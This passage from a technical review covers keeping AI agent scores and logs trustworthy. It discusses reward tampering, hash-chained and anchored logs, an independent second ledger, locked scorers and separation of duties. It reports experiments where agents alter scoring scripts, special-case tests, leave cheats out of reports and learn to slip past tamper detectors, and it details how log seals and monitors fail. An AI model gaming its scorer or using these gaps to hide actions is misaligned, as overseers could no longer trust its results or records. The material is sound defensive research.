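A language model used as a scorer can be confused even without a misleading file name or a faulty counting rule. Surapani and colleagues point out that an AI agent, unlike an ordinary program, decides how to use its authority by a probabilistic process that depends on its prompt. The same is true of a grading model, so a sentence in the submission can change its verdict even when a capability restricts where it writes that verdict.

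### Tampering with the reward function or its inputs

Access controls limit what an agent can change. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) asked when an agent would gain from changing something. In reinforcement learning, a training process adjusts an agent toward actions that earn more reward. The researchers drew causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects and connect the agent's decisions, its rewards and other facts about the world. An agent can have an incentive to influence something as a means to reward only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward. Such a path shows that the incentive is possible, but not that the agent has it.

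The analysis distinguishes reward function tampering, which changes the program that computes the reward or the feedback used to train that program, from input tampering, which falsifies the information the program receives without changing the program. In the notation V(x, c, d), the reward function corresponds roughly to V together with c and d, and its input is what the scorer observes of the agent's work.

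In the running example, an agent on a grid should push diamonds, not rocks, into a goal area. Special squares let the agent switch the values of rocks and diamonds, each between −1 and +1. An agent that maximizes its reward sets both values to +1 and pushes both objects into the goal area. In another version, the agent can add fake diamonds to what the reward function observes, like taping pictures to a camera lens.

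To remove the agent's incentive to alter its reward function, designers can make the agent judge its plans by the reward function in force when it makes them. At time k, the agent values a future state S_t by R(S_t; Θ_k) instead of R(S_t; Θ_t), where Θ_k is the reward function's settings at time k and Θ_t is its settings at the later time t. The agent then gains nothing directly by changing the future settings.

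In the grid, the reward function starts out wrongly favouring rocks, and meeting the user corrects it. An agent that expects its later choices to follow the corrected function will avoid the user and gather rocks. An agent that plans as though it will always follow the current function has no reason to avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and then gathers diamonds. This second result requires that the reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions, and that rewards depend only on the state of the world.

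One proposal for addressing input tampering is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. An agent rewarded for diamonds would then get nothing for a fake one if its own model of the world represents it as fake. However, if the reward function misinterprets some belief states, the agent may gain reward by entering them.

Everitt and colleagues do not count gaming as tampering. In gaming, the agent reaches a state that an untouched reward function wrongly rates highly. The 40-test case is probably gaming, because the rule about crashes was in the scorer from the start. Submitting a settings file that the scorer applies is closer to reward function tampering. An agent can do both in the same submission through the same handoff, so write permissions cannot separate them. They need different fixes, because engineers can stop the scorer from reading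 the settings file but have to rewrite the rule about crashes.

### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

Decoupled approval changes the training process so that successful tampering does not reinforce itself. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) develops a version in which the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy. The agent carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other, called the query. Training then adjusts the policy using only the query's rating.

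Suppose the supervisor would rate honest work 1 and tampering 0, but tampering adds 10 to any rating given at that step. In ordinary training, tampering receives 0 + 10 = 10 and honest work receives 1, so training favours tampering. With decoupling, if the action carried out tampers, a query about honest work receives 11 and a query about tampering receives 10. If the action does not tamper, the ratings are 1 and 0, so honest work is rated 1 higher in both cases.

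The proof for one of the two algorithms generalizes this. Let g(k) be the change to the policy that makes the query action k more likely, δ(k) the supervisor's true rating, and b the amount that tampering adds. The average update is the average of (δ(k) + b) · g(k). Since the agent drew the query independently of the action that produced b, the average of b · g(k) equals the average of b times the average of g(k). The average of g(k) under the policy is zero, so tampering doesn't change the average update.

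The researchers tested the method in a simulated 3D world where the agent collected apples and the positions of movable blocks stored the feedback. A standard agent tampered in 78% of episodes. An agent trained on approval of its own actions tampered in 18%, and the decoupled version of the same algorithm in 6%. An agent trained directly on the true rewards also disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, so the decoupled agent's remaining tampering is probably mostly accidental. The standard agent's result came from only three training runs, and each of the others from two. A network trained on the true rewards served as the supervisor.

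The same experiment shows how a detector can fail when an agent is trained against it. The detector had caught every case of tampering by a separate standard agent. When the researchers used the detector to penalize an agent during training, that agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% it did so without triggering the detector.

Decoupled approval depends on two assumptions. The supervisor must rate actions accurately, which is harder when nobody sees the results. Tampering must also add the same amount to the feedback whatever the query was. Uesato and colleagues consider this second assumption too strong for many real settings. They mention "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise the feedback only for queries about those same actions.

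The crash example violates the second assumption in this way. Crashing raises the score of only the submission that crashes. If the scorer tested a submission that the agent had proposed but not used, the tests would still crash and the score would still be 1.0.

### Who may raise the level of trust

The declared handoff takes untrusted work and produces a trusted score. In information-flow theory, this step is an endorsement, meaning that it treats data as more trustworthy than the things that influenced it. In *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017) observe that real systems cannot do without such steps, and they try to limit how an attacker can exploit them.

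They place two conditions on endorsement. Only trusted influences may determine whether the program reaches the endorsement, and whoever wrote the data must have been able to read the information in it. They call an endorsement that meets the second condition transparent.

A password checker shows why the second condition matters. The checker has to endorse a guess from an untrusted user before comparing it with the stored password. If faulty code passes the stored password to the checker as the guess, a user who does not know the password can log in. Similarly, in a sealed-bid auction, Bob could submit "Alice's bid plus one" without being able to see her bid. Earlier type systems, which check labels before a program runs, accepted both programs.

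Both conditions apply to scoring. Under the first, the agent should not decide when the handoff happens or which material the scorer relies on. The coding agent's scorer partly meets this condition by copying a fixed workspace after the agent's turn. The second applies when submitted code runs where it can read the reference data d. The code's output may then contain expected answers that the agent never had, as Bob's bid contained Alice's. The score's integrity therefore depends partly on keeping d secret, so the scorer should run the code where it cannot read the answers and compare the output elsewhere.

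Cecchetti and colleagues prove that their small language enforces these conditions, including that data that is both secret and untrusted can never influence anything public and trusted. The proof does not cover whether an endorsement is wise. In the 40-test case, the rules permit the endorsement because a trusted program reaches it at a fixed point and the submission contains nothing its author could not read. *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (Cecchetti, 2025) later extended the approach to information that leaks through a program's progress, such as whether it continues running. That work is about leaked secrets, but the crash example also depends on whether a test finishes.

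Agents complicate the first condition because they write programs. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a formal language for agents and information flow, in which code generated by the agent can contain an endorsement command. Its appendix discusses when that is reasonable and offers two restricted versions of the command, but does not formally characterize what they achieve. For a scorer, the safe choice is to keep endorsement out of the agent's code.

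Louck presents the memory design described earlier as an application of this theory, but uses "transparent endorsement" differently, to mean only that a trusted party must vouch for the data. This requirement would not reject a submission that contains secrets its author could not read.

### The value of a single channel

Despite these limits, write restrictions make the problem much easier to investigate by moving it to one declared channel. If someone doubts a score, the explanation must lie in x, c, d or the scoring program, so they don't have to consider everything the agent did on the machine. The evaluator can keep copies of all four.

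Keeping those copies also lets engineers reverse some errors. If they later discover the faulty rule about crashes, they can correct it, rescore the stored submissions and change the 1.0 back to 0.75. This works best for benchmarks, because correcting the record does not undo training that has already used the false score.

The defender can also choose what the channel accepts. Accepting only a numerical answer, rather than a whole directory, prevents the agent from submitting a settings file. A scorer that accepts only named source files and supplies its own settings removes k from the submission, but it can't be used for tasks where the agent has to change the settings. A short patch is also easier for a person to review than a large program.

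Some experimental evidence supports closing the other routes. *RewardHackingAgents* (2026), a benchmark for agents that do machine-learning engineering, found that attempts to tamper with the evaluator were common under natural behaviour and that locking the evaluator eliminated them. That result does not show how often submitted work misleads a locked evaluator.

Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. This is a good reason to also change what training rewards, but an evaluator who receives a finished model cannot change how it was trained and still has to protect the score.

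This approach helps monitors less, because their evidence comes through several channels and rescoring it would happen too late to block an action.

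## Experiments on agent logs: sealing the record and adding a second writer

A scorer can copy the agent's work at a single moment, but log entries arrive throughout the run, and the harness controls what it sends. In the coding example, an investigator who reads the log a month later has reason to doubt it even if the log service never lost an entry. Somebody who controls the service may have changed old entries, or the harness may have written a false account in the first place. Hash chains address later changes, but the investigator needs a record from another source to check whether the original account was false.

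### A hash chain on three entries

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. Changing one character of the data produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share one. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also covers the fingerprint before it. As dos Santos (2026) gives it in *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, the formula is

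h_i = H(r_i ‖ h_{i−1})

Here r_i is entry number i, H is the hash function, ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end, and h_0 is a fixed starting value.

Suppose the coding agent's log has three entries: the agent edited the parser, it ran the tests and 10 of 40 failed, and it posted a progress report. The log stores a fingerprint with each entry. Shortened to two characters, the fingerprints might be 7c, a1 and 4e. To check the log, a program starts from h_0, recalculates each fingerprint and compares it with the stored one.

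| What happened to the log | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7c | a1 | 4e | passes |
| Someone changed entry 2 to "no tests failed" | 7c | stored a1, recalculated d9 | 4e | fails at entry 2 |
| Someone removed entry 2 | 7c | gone | stored 4e, recalculated 58 | fails at entry 3 |
| Someone removed entry 3 | 7c | a1 | gone | passes |
| Someone changed entry 2 and recalculated the rest | 7c | d9 | b3 | passes |

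The last two rows show the weak points. A log that stops early looks the same as a log of a shorter run. And because H is public, anyone who can write to the whole log can change an entry and recalculate every fingerprint after it. That takes two calculations here, and very little time even for a long log. So a plain chain detects accidental changes and tampering by people who can write to only part of the log. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for AI-assisted genome design, acknowledges this limit in its own log, where one administrator controls both the entries and the program that checks them.

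### Secret keys and outside copies

Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, credits linked fingerprints to Haber and Stornetta, who used them in the early 1990s to put trustworthy dates on documents. Schneier and Kelsey later designed logs for untrusted machines so that an intruder cannot secretly alter entries written before the break-in.

One way to prevent a rebuild is to make the fingerprint depend on a secret key. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) proves that this works for a log whose fingerprints also cover each entry's number. If someone without the key changes the log, everything before the first altered entry stays the same, so the check uses the right previous fingerprint. The altered entry can then pass only if it carries a valid keyed fingerprint for content that the key holder never put there, and producing one without the key would require breaking the underlying cryptography.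 The proof does not cover entries written since the last checkpoint, which someone could still cut off the end of the log.

Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, tested a keyed chain on logs of ten entries. The test covered five kinds of alteration: a changed field, a deleted entry, two entries in the wrong order, and two kinds of forged fingerprint. Fernandez repeated each 100 times, and the check caught all 500. This is closer to five tests than to 500, because the check is a calculation and alterations of the same kind fail it for the same reason each time. The test did not include removing the end of the log, which a key alone does not prevent.

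The result depends on the attacker not knowing the key. In the coding example, the log service could keep the key on its own machine, where the agent's commands cannot read it. If the harness kept it in a file that those commands can read, the agent could rebuild the chain as easily as if there were no key. Checking this kind of fingerprint takes the same key as making it, so an auditor who can check the record could also forge it. Digital signatures avoid that by using a private key to sign and a public one to check. Neither method protects against the party that makes the fingerprints or signatures. Seyedkazemi Ardebili says that whoever holds *NovaFabric*'s signing key can sign a false record and that no later check will detect it.

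An anchor also protects old entries from the key holder. Suppose the log service sends an outside party "three entries, ending in 4e". A rebuilt log would end in b3, and a shortened one would have two entries and end in a1, so neither would match. The count and the fingerprint must both come from somewhere the log's owner cannot change. Dos Santos lists several possibilities, including a trusted time-stamping service, storage that permits only one write, and a public log. An anchor protects only the entries the log contained when the service sent it, so later entries remain open to change until the next anchor.

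### What sealing a log costs

To check one entry against an anchored chain, an auditor also needs every later entry. A Merkle tree shortens the check. The log service hashes the entries' fingerprints in pairs, then repeats this with the results until one fingerprint, the root, remains. To prove that an entry belongs to the tree, the service supplies the fingerprint paired with the entry's branch at each level, and the auditor recalculates the path up to the root. A tree of a million entries has about 20 levels, since 2 to the power of 20 is 1,048,576, so the proof needs only about 20 fingerprints. Crosby and Wallach designed efficient trees of this kind for logs in 2009.

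*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines all of these parts and measures the overhead. Its recorder chains each event to the last, builds a tree over every 100 events, and publishes the root on a blockchain. Recording an event took about 48 microseconds at the median and used 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. The delay would be negligible for an agent that waits seconds for a model's reply. Anchoring 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, a projection from measured usage and assumed fees, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

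Anchoring more often costs more but shortens the period in which someone could rewrite recent events. At one event per second, the $2.30 arrangement leaves 100 seconds. Anchoring every ten events cuts this to ten seconds and costs about $23. But few organisations need a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. They recommend public anchoring for disputes between organisations that have not already agreed on a trusted third party.

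They also altered a simulated log of 10,000 events at ten positions. By itself, the chain caught edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions but missed them at the final entry, because no entry follows it. The trees caught the changes to the final entry too. Only the anchor exposed a fork, in which the log's owner keeps two versions with the same beginning, each a valid chain, and shows them to different people.

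None of this ensures that the log is complete. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals, because their recorder protects the events that reach it and cannot detect the others. They suggest running the tool gateway on hardware that can prove which software it is running, to make the recorder harder to bypass, but they have not built this. A recorder can miss a lot even when nothing tries to bypass it. *NovaFabric* captured every expected model call and tool call in its tests, yet its average completeness score was only 0.65 when measured against all the evidence declared in ten test scenarios.

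### Why a seal cannot show that a log is complete

Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that better cryptography cannot close this gap. The proof concerns claims of the form "every action of this kind followed the policy". In the main example, a firm says that a person approved every external email with an attachment before its agent sent it. An auditor reads some records and returns one of three verdicts: supported, contradicted or undecidable. A method for reaching verdicts is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

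Zhao assumes that the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes and signs its own log, and that this party may omit actions but never invents them. Zhao also assumes that other parties, such as the team that runs the mail gateway, accurately record whatever passes through their systems.

The proof compares two histories. In one, the agent sent two emails, both with approval, and the log contains both. In the other, it also sent a third without approval, and the log omits it. The two logs are identical, so any audit method that uses only the log must return the same verdict for both histories. "Supported" would be wrong for the history with three emails, and "contradicted" would be wrong for the history with two. A sound method can therefore return only "undecidable". Signatures, hash chains and anchors make no difference, because they cover the entries that the team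 submitted, which are the same in both histories.

The argument assumes only that a violation could have happened without changing any independent record the auditor reads. This assumption fails if every email must pass through a mail gateway, because the gateway's log would differ depending on whether the violation happened.

A second record may still leave questions open. In one of Zhao's constructed cases, a signed log passes every check and lists three emails, while the gateway lists four from the same account. The log may have dropped an entry, the agent may have sent the fourth email by a route the harness does not log, or a person may have used the account. The auditor can say that something is missing but not who sent the email. It is easier to contradict a claim that every email the agent sent was approved than to support it, because the auditor needs only one email that the agent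 demonstrably sent and a complete list of approvals that does not cover it.

Under Zhao's strict standard, a sound method must never be wrong. An auditor who accepts some risk of error might reasonably trust the log of a well-tested harness that nobody had a motive to falsify. How far that trust is justified depends on how harnesses behave in practice, which the proof does not address. Zhao's examples are invented for teaching, and the method is untested.

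### Sixteen frameworks and a false record with a valid seal

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the source code of sixteen open-source agent frameworks, including OpenHands, Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline, for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. None keeps one. Three keep an append-only audit log that the framework itself writes, and the other thirteen keep no such log. In a separate rating of session records, fourteen of the frameworks either had no durable record or rewrote or deleted it in normal operation.

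A language model did the reading and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company repeated the work and agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts, giving the remaining framework partial credit where the first model gave none. People re-judged a sample of verdicts about other properties and agreed with the model on 26 of 33. This was just under the researchers' 80% minimum, so they drew no conclusions about those properties. No person re-judged the verdicts on checkable records in this way. The audit left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

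Dai and colleagues then tested a seal against a dishonest writer. They added a hash chain to the coding harness aider and changed the harness to write false records during the run. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain passed its own check in all 28. The formula guarantees this result, because H gives a valid fingerprint for any entry, true or false. The test is still useful as a demonstration, because a buyer who hears that a product has tamper-proof logs may assume they are also accurate.

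Records also lose content when nobody tampers with them. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends several in one reply, or a call with an invalid argument, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model again. It saves neither the reply nor the rejection. This happened in 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5. The records look orderly and everything in them is true, but an investigator could not tell from them whether the model had tried to do something else before it settled on an acceptable action.

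Such gaps are uncommon. Among 365 records that nobody had altered, the researchers found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent. That is somewhat reassuring for an auditor who trusts ordinary harnesses. But the misleading records look the same as the others, and the researchers found them only because they had a second account of each run.

### What readers noticed

To measure whether an experienced reader could spot a false record by its inconsistencies, Dai and colleagues ran five harnesses on fourteen short coding tasks and gave the records to three language models. Each model received one record at a time, along with the output of the failing test before the run and the code change at the end, neither of which the harness had written. The model had to name the fault the agent was addressing, quote its evidence, and judge whether anyone had altered the record.

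On the first 140 runs, the models named the fault in 74% to 91% of cases, compared with 17% or less when they had only the final code. The models also labelled their quotations by whether these rested on more than the agent's own words, and a fixed rule then checked where each quotation came from. All three models overstated how much support they had beyond the agent's words, by 18, 46 and 55 percentage points.

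For the alteration test, the researchers copied 115 records and made one change to each copy by removing an item, rewriting one, or adding something that never happened. They refined the changes until a strong model that saw both versions side by side could not reliably identify the altered one. Twenty people also took part. Three of them read each copy, and the majority decided.

| Reader | Altered copies it called altered | Clean originals it called altered |
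|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini flagged 85% of the altered records, but it also flagged two in five of the clean ones. The gap between its two rates is 43 points, about the same as Claude's 44. The researchers had replaced repeated passages with placeholders, which raised Gemini's false-alarm rate by about ten points.

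The researchers also asked Claude and DeepSeek directly whether the records from the altered aider harness were faithful. When a reply was missing from the records, Claude called 7 of 14 unfaithful and DeepSeek called 8. But Claude called 5 of 13 faithful records unfaithful, and DeepSeek 11 of 14, so neither could reliably tell that something was missing. Claude flagged all 14 inserted sentences when asked outright. When asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted those sentences as if they were the agent's own report. An investigator who did not already suspect tampering would probably do the same.

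These rates apply to careful, single changes in short records. A clumsy forgery would be easier to notice, and a reader with access to the repository or the people involved could check more. But nothing in the results suggests that a better reader would catch omissions. A well-made omission leaves nothing in the record to find, which is also why Zhao's two histories are indistinguishable.

### A ledger outside the harness

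A second writer is a process outside the harness's control that keeps its own record of the run. Dai and colleagues placed theirs at two points the harness cannot bypass. A proxy copied every request to the model and every reply, and another component, on the machine where the agent worked, recorded each process that started and each file that changed. Both wrote to a ledger outside the harness, and a hash chain and a public time-stamping service protected the ledger's entries. Sealing makes more sense here because the entries come from a source other than the party under suspicion.

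A program then compares the ledger with the harness's record. The harness omitted any model reply that appears only in the ledger, and invented or rewrote any sentence that appears only in the record. Each record format needs a rule of 15 to 26 lines for splitting the file into items and a list of exemptions for text that the harness legitimately writes itself. On the 28 false aider records that had passed their own seal, the comparison found every falsehood.

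The harder tests gave the program one unfamiliar record at a time, as an auditor would receive it.

| Records | When the researchers fixed the rules | Alterations found | Clean records flagged as containing false items |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek runs, five harnesses | Partly after reading the records | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses | Before the runs | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
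| Later runs, the other two harnesses | Before the runs | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The false-alarm rate of 1 in 115 is too favourable. With only the exemptions the researchers had named in advance, the program flagged 37 of those 115 clean records, mostly because a run's final tool output never goes back to the model and so never passes through the proxy. The researchers then extended an existing exemption to cover this case. An engineer working with a new harness will probably also get many false alarms from the first version of the rules.

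The GPT-5.5 runs are better evidence because the researchers committed every rule before the first run. The search for invented or rewritten items raised no false alarms in 84 clean records, which is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5%. The search for omissions flagged 15 of the same 84 records, and in each case SWE-agent really had dropped tool calls. To check that the rules were not too loose, the researchers compared each of 199 clean records with the ledger of a different run, and the program flagged every one.

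Giving a model the ledger to read was much less useful than having a program compare it with the record. The models named the fault about as often with the ledger as without it, and Claude did slightly worse with it on the GPT-5.5 runs. The researchers did not ask the models to look for alterations using the ledger, so it might still help a model find them better than the record alone would.

### A forger who knows the rules

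To test whether a forger could evade a fixed comparison, Dai and colleagues gave a language model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger's contents, and asked it to add one false item to each of 50 records without being detected. They ran the test twice. All 65 attempts that used newly written text failed. But the original check tested only whether an item appeared in the ledger, so all 35 attempts that repeated a genuine sentence in the wrong place passed.

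The repair was one line of code that lets each ledger item account for only one item in the record. With it, the program caught all 50 attempts in the second round, even though the forger knew about the repair. The stricter rule also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from Cline, which the original rule had passed. An operator therefore has to choose between the original rule, which has a known gap, and the stricter rule, which raises some false alarms.

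This test was narrower than an attack on a live system. The forger could only add material to finished records. It did not control a running harness, and nobody asked it to hide an omission from the rules.

A harness could also deceive the model. In 14 runs, the researchers changed any failing test output to a pass before it reached the model or the record. The proxy copied the false result because the harness had sent it to the model, so a ledger of model traffic alone would have confirmed it. The component on the machine had recorded the test program's exit code, the number a program returns to signal success or failure. This exposed the deception in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide. The component raised no alarm in 14 control runs.

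### Who keeps the second record

The researchers treated the harness as the adversary and assumed that the operator, who ran the sandbox, was honest. The harness had no write access to the ledger's database, and in the GPT-5.5 runs it could reach the network only through the proxy. These technical barriers do not restrain the operator, so a company in a dispute over its own agent could rewrite both the record and the ledger to match.

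The model provider may keep copies of every call, which offers a partial answer. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls in the GPT-5.5 runs. The copies matched the ledger byte for byte and led to the same findings. But they contain only model traffic, so they would not reveal that a harness was giving the model false information. They are also less independent when the same company built the model and runs the agent, because it then holds both records.

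The services that an agent uses could keep records too. In *Notarized Agents* (2026), the service that receives a request issues a receipt, and outside witnesses co-sign the log of receipts so that the log's operator cannot secretly rewrite it. In the coding example, the ticket system could issue a receipt for each post. The design guarantees each receipt that an owner retrieves, but not that the set is complete. An empty log could mean that the agent did nothing or that it acted somewhere that issues no receipts, and a service that colludes with the agent's operator can issue false ones. Zhao recommends naming a second writer for each class of consequential action and routinely comparing the accounts, while keeping only the fields that the comparison needs. A full copy of model traffic would contain the company's code and whatever customers wrote in their tickets.

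Some events leave little trace in any of these records. If a harness changes the last tool output of a run, the exit code is the only thing in Dai and colleagues' ledger to check it against. Their search for invented items also skips the prompts that a harness writes, because nobody else witnesses them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) lists actions through unlogged channels and floods of events that overwhelm the logger as open problems, even for isolated, signed logs. The tasks in *Hearsay* lasted at most seven minutes, so they would not reveal how well a ledger works when an agent runs for days. In those tasks the ledger needed about as much storage as the records themselves, and 2.8 times as much in the form the researchers used.

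The experiments also did not test an agent that works against the ledger. The agents in *Hearsay* were ordinary coding agents with no reason to mislead anyone. An agent with administrator rights on the machine might be able to stop the component that records processes, unless that component runs outside the container. Even with perfect isolation, the agent could influence what the second writer observes. As with the 40 tests, the process that reports the exit code may be running the agent's own code, so the ledger may contain an accurate copy of a misleading result.

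A second writer is therefore most useful for questions about what passed between the model, the harness and the machine. In the coding example, its record could show that the agent ran a command that the harness's log omits, or that a "successful test" message came from a program the agent had started. An investigator has time to compare the two records, but a monitor would do better to read the ledger instead of the harness's log. Dai and colleagues compared finished records and did not test a monitor that reads the ledger.

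## Experiments on locking the scorer and separating duties

A second writer helps an investigator discover that a recorded test result was false. A scorer can go further by running its own copy of the tests, so that the agent's changes to them don't affect the score. Experiments have measured how well this works and what its drawbacks are. They have also shown what agents do when the test itself is wrong, a problem that locking cannot fix.

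### Two routes to a false score

*RewardHackingAgents* gives an agent a machine-learning project and the task of improving a test score. The three projects are predicting credit risk, classifying small images and judging the sentiment of sentences. Each run starts with a fresh workspace that contains the training script, the scoring script and the data. The agent proposes edits, the benchmark applies them, and then training and scoring run.

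The agent can get a false score by changing the scoring script or by letting the training script read test data that the model should not see before the test. In the notation V(x, c, d), changing the scoring script alters V, and leaking test data makes the submission x depend on d.

The benchmark compares four regimes: one leaves everything editable, one locks the scorer, one denies the training script access to the test data, and one combines both defences. To measure the worst case, the researchers ran a scripted attack that always tried both to edit the scorer and to access the test data through the training script. They ran it 120 times per regime with each of two small language models, and the results were the same for both models.

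| Regime | Altered scorer succeeded | Test-data leak succeeded | Either succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| All editable | 120 of 120 | 120 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Scorer locked | 0 | 120 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Test data denied | 120 of 120 | 0 | 120 of 120 |
| Both defences | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last column have a statistical upper bound of about 3%. But a script does the same thing each time, so 120 runs probably add little to what a few runs per project would show. The middle rows are more informative, because each defence closed one route and left the other fully open. For example, a locked scorer can correctly report a high score for a model that has memorized the answers.

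### A clean copy instead of a forbidden write

In the locked regime, the agent can still edit the scoring script, but the benchmark records the edit and computes the score with a clean copy kept outside the workspace. The edit therefore cannot change the reported score, so the zeros for an altered scorer follow from the design.

A rule that forbids writing to a file has to hold throughout the run against every program the agent can start, some of which may have administrator rights. A clean copy of the file only has to stay out of the agent's reach until the scorer uses it. The agent can still edit its own copy for good reasons, such as adding a debugging message, and engineers can examine the altered copy as evidence.

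Forbidding the agent from changing the scorer also has advantages over scoring with a clean copy. The agent learns of the refusal immediately, whereas an agent with an altered scorer may spend the rest of the run improving a meaningless number. Anyone who reads that number from the workspace instead of the official record would also get a false score. The clean copy helps only if its settings also come from outside the workspace.

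*ImpossibleBench* (2025) tested a similar lock on coding tasks with tests that no correct solution can pass, so any pass must come from cheating. In its "read-only" setting, the scorer reversed the agent's changes to the tests before running them. The lock worked well against Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by changing tests, and it preserved performance on legitimate tasks. It did not stop special-casing, in which the submitted code checks for a test's input and returns the expected answer. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to near zero but made agents worse at the original tasks, presumably because they could no longer check their work.

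Locking adds some run time. *RewardHackingAgents* found that the combined regime added about 2% to the median run time when the agent made no edits. With unscripted agents, the regimes that lock the scorer added 25% to 31%, which the paper attributes to extra scoring runs and checks.

### How often unscripted agents interfered

The researchers also ran two types of agent without an attack script, asking them only to improve the score. These agents tried to alter the scorer in half of their runs and never tried to read the test data during training. The score was compromised in half of the runs with an editable scorer and in none of the runs with a locked one.

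The rate of 0.5 is hard to interpret because the paper combines two agent types, each of which supplied 120 of the 240 runs per regime and model, and does not report their rates separately. One type may have altered the scorer in every run and the other in none. The rate would then reflect how the two types were set up and would be weak evidence of how often agents in general interfere. The published results do not show whether this happened, and the rate may also be rounded, since the abstract gives it as "≈ 50%".

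The models are also weak. TinyLlama has about 1 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 about 7 billion, so both are far smaller than the models companies use as coding agents. A stronger model might have found the test data useful, so the absence of leakage attempts is not very reassuring.

The data restriction also has a technical limit. The benchmark logs and blocks file access from within the process that runs the training code, and the researchers acknowledge that the logging can miss reads by other programs that this process starts. The study did not cover escapes through the operating system. The experiment therefore shows which route each defence covers, but not whether the defences would hold against a capable agent trying to get around them.

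### Newer models and an open scorer

*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models on the programming-contest tasks from *ImpossibleBench*. The agents could edit the tests, and the official result was based on the workspace as they left it, so an altered test would have counted. Sonnet passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks, Opus 5 of 180 and Haiku 2 of 120. Including a further condition, there were 55 cheats, all of which special-cased the submitted code. None left an altered test, so a locked scorer would have accepted all 55.

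This is the third route from the coding example, in which misleading work passes through the declared handoff. Detecting it requires examining the work. Ghosh kept a signed record of every tool call outside the container. Fixed rules applied to that record caught 27 of the 55 cheats. A language model that read the full record caught all 55 but also flagged 5 of 202 honest passes.

The same judge caught all 55 cheats when it read only the agent's final report. When asked for a report after the task, the agents named the special case every time. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus did not mention it in any of their 52 cheats. Asking for a report is therefore an easy addition to a locked scorer, at least for these models. But no agent in the experiment lied in its report, so the judge was not tested on false reports.

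An outside record would matter more against such an agent. In a scripted demonstration, rewriting a transcript kept on the agent's side once was enough to hide two tool calls from a simple keyword check, but the signed record still contained them. Sonnet never altered its transcript in 40 trial runs.

### Separating the proposal from the approval

Under separation of duty, whoever does the work does not also certify it. A locked scorer applies this principle to a test result, and *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) applies it to everything an agent does on a machine. A planner drafts an action, and a policy gate made of ordinary code allows it, refuses it or asks a person. An executor carries out approved actions, and an auditor reviews the ledger in which the other components record each step. The agent cannot write to the gate, the policy or the ledger.

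As in CXI, each approval works only once and only for the exact content approved, in this case the file to be run. The executor checks the file's fingerprint again just before running it. Jing added both features after tests showed that an agent could change a file after approval or reuse an old approval.

The benchmark has 313 cases, including 54 ordinary tasks and 117 usable cases in which a dangerous command is disguised so that simple text rules may miss it. Jing assumed that the agent might approve its own requests, so every request for human approval counts as a success for the attacker.

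| Configuration | Disguised commands allowed, of 117 | Ordinary tasks refused, of 54 |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 115 (98.3%) | 0 |
| Gate that checks the command's text | 51 (43.6%) | 0 |
| All four roles | 36 (30.8%) | 0 |
| With the fingerprint check before execution | 36 (30.8%) | 0 |
| With an operating-system sandbox | 9 (7.7%) | 6 (11.1%) |

The fingerprint check made no difference to disguised commands because it is meant to protect the approval process. In a separate group of 31 attacks on that process, such as changing a file after approval, it raised the share blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. Separating the roles protected the approvals, but a large part of the protection against disguised commands came from the sandbox, a conventional form of confinement. It limits where programs can write, regardless of the gate's decision, and accounts for the drop from 36 to 9.

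The sandbox also caused all the lost work. The gate allows writing in the workspace and a temporary area, but the sandbox allows it only in the session's working folder, so the gate approved some tasks that the sandbox then blocked. Matching the two sets of rules should recover some of this work. Five other refusals came from an error in the simulation, and Jing removed them from the count.

The sandbox results in the table come from a simulation. Jing also ran 94 of the disguised commands against the real sandbox. Of the 66 that properly tested it, 5 had an effect. That rate, 7.6%, is close to the simulated 7.7%, but none of the five were among the five commands that the simulation had predicted would get through. Three deleted files inside the workspace, one deleted a file outside it, which the sandbox should have prevented, and one gave an unreliable result because of leftover files.

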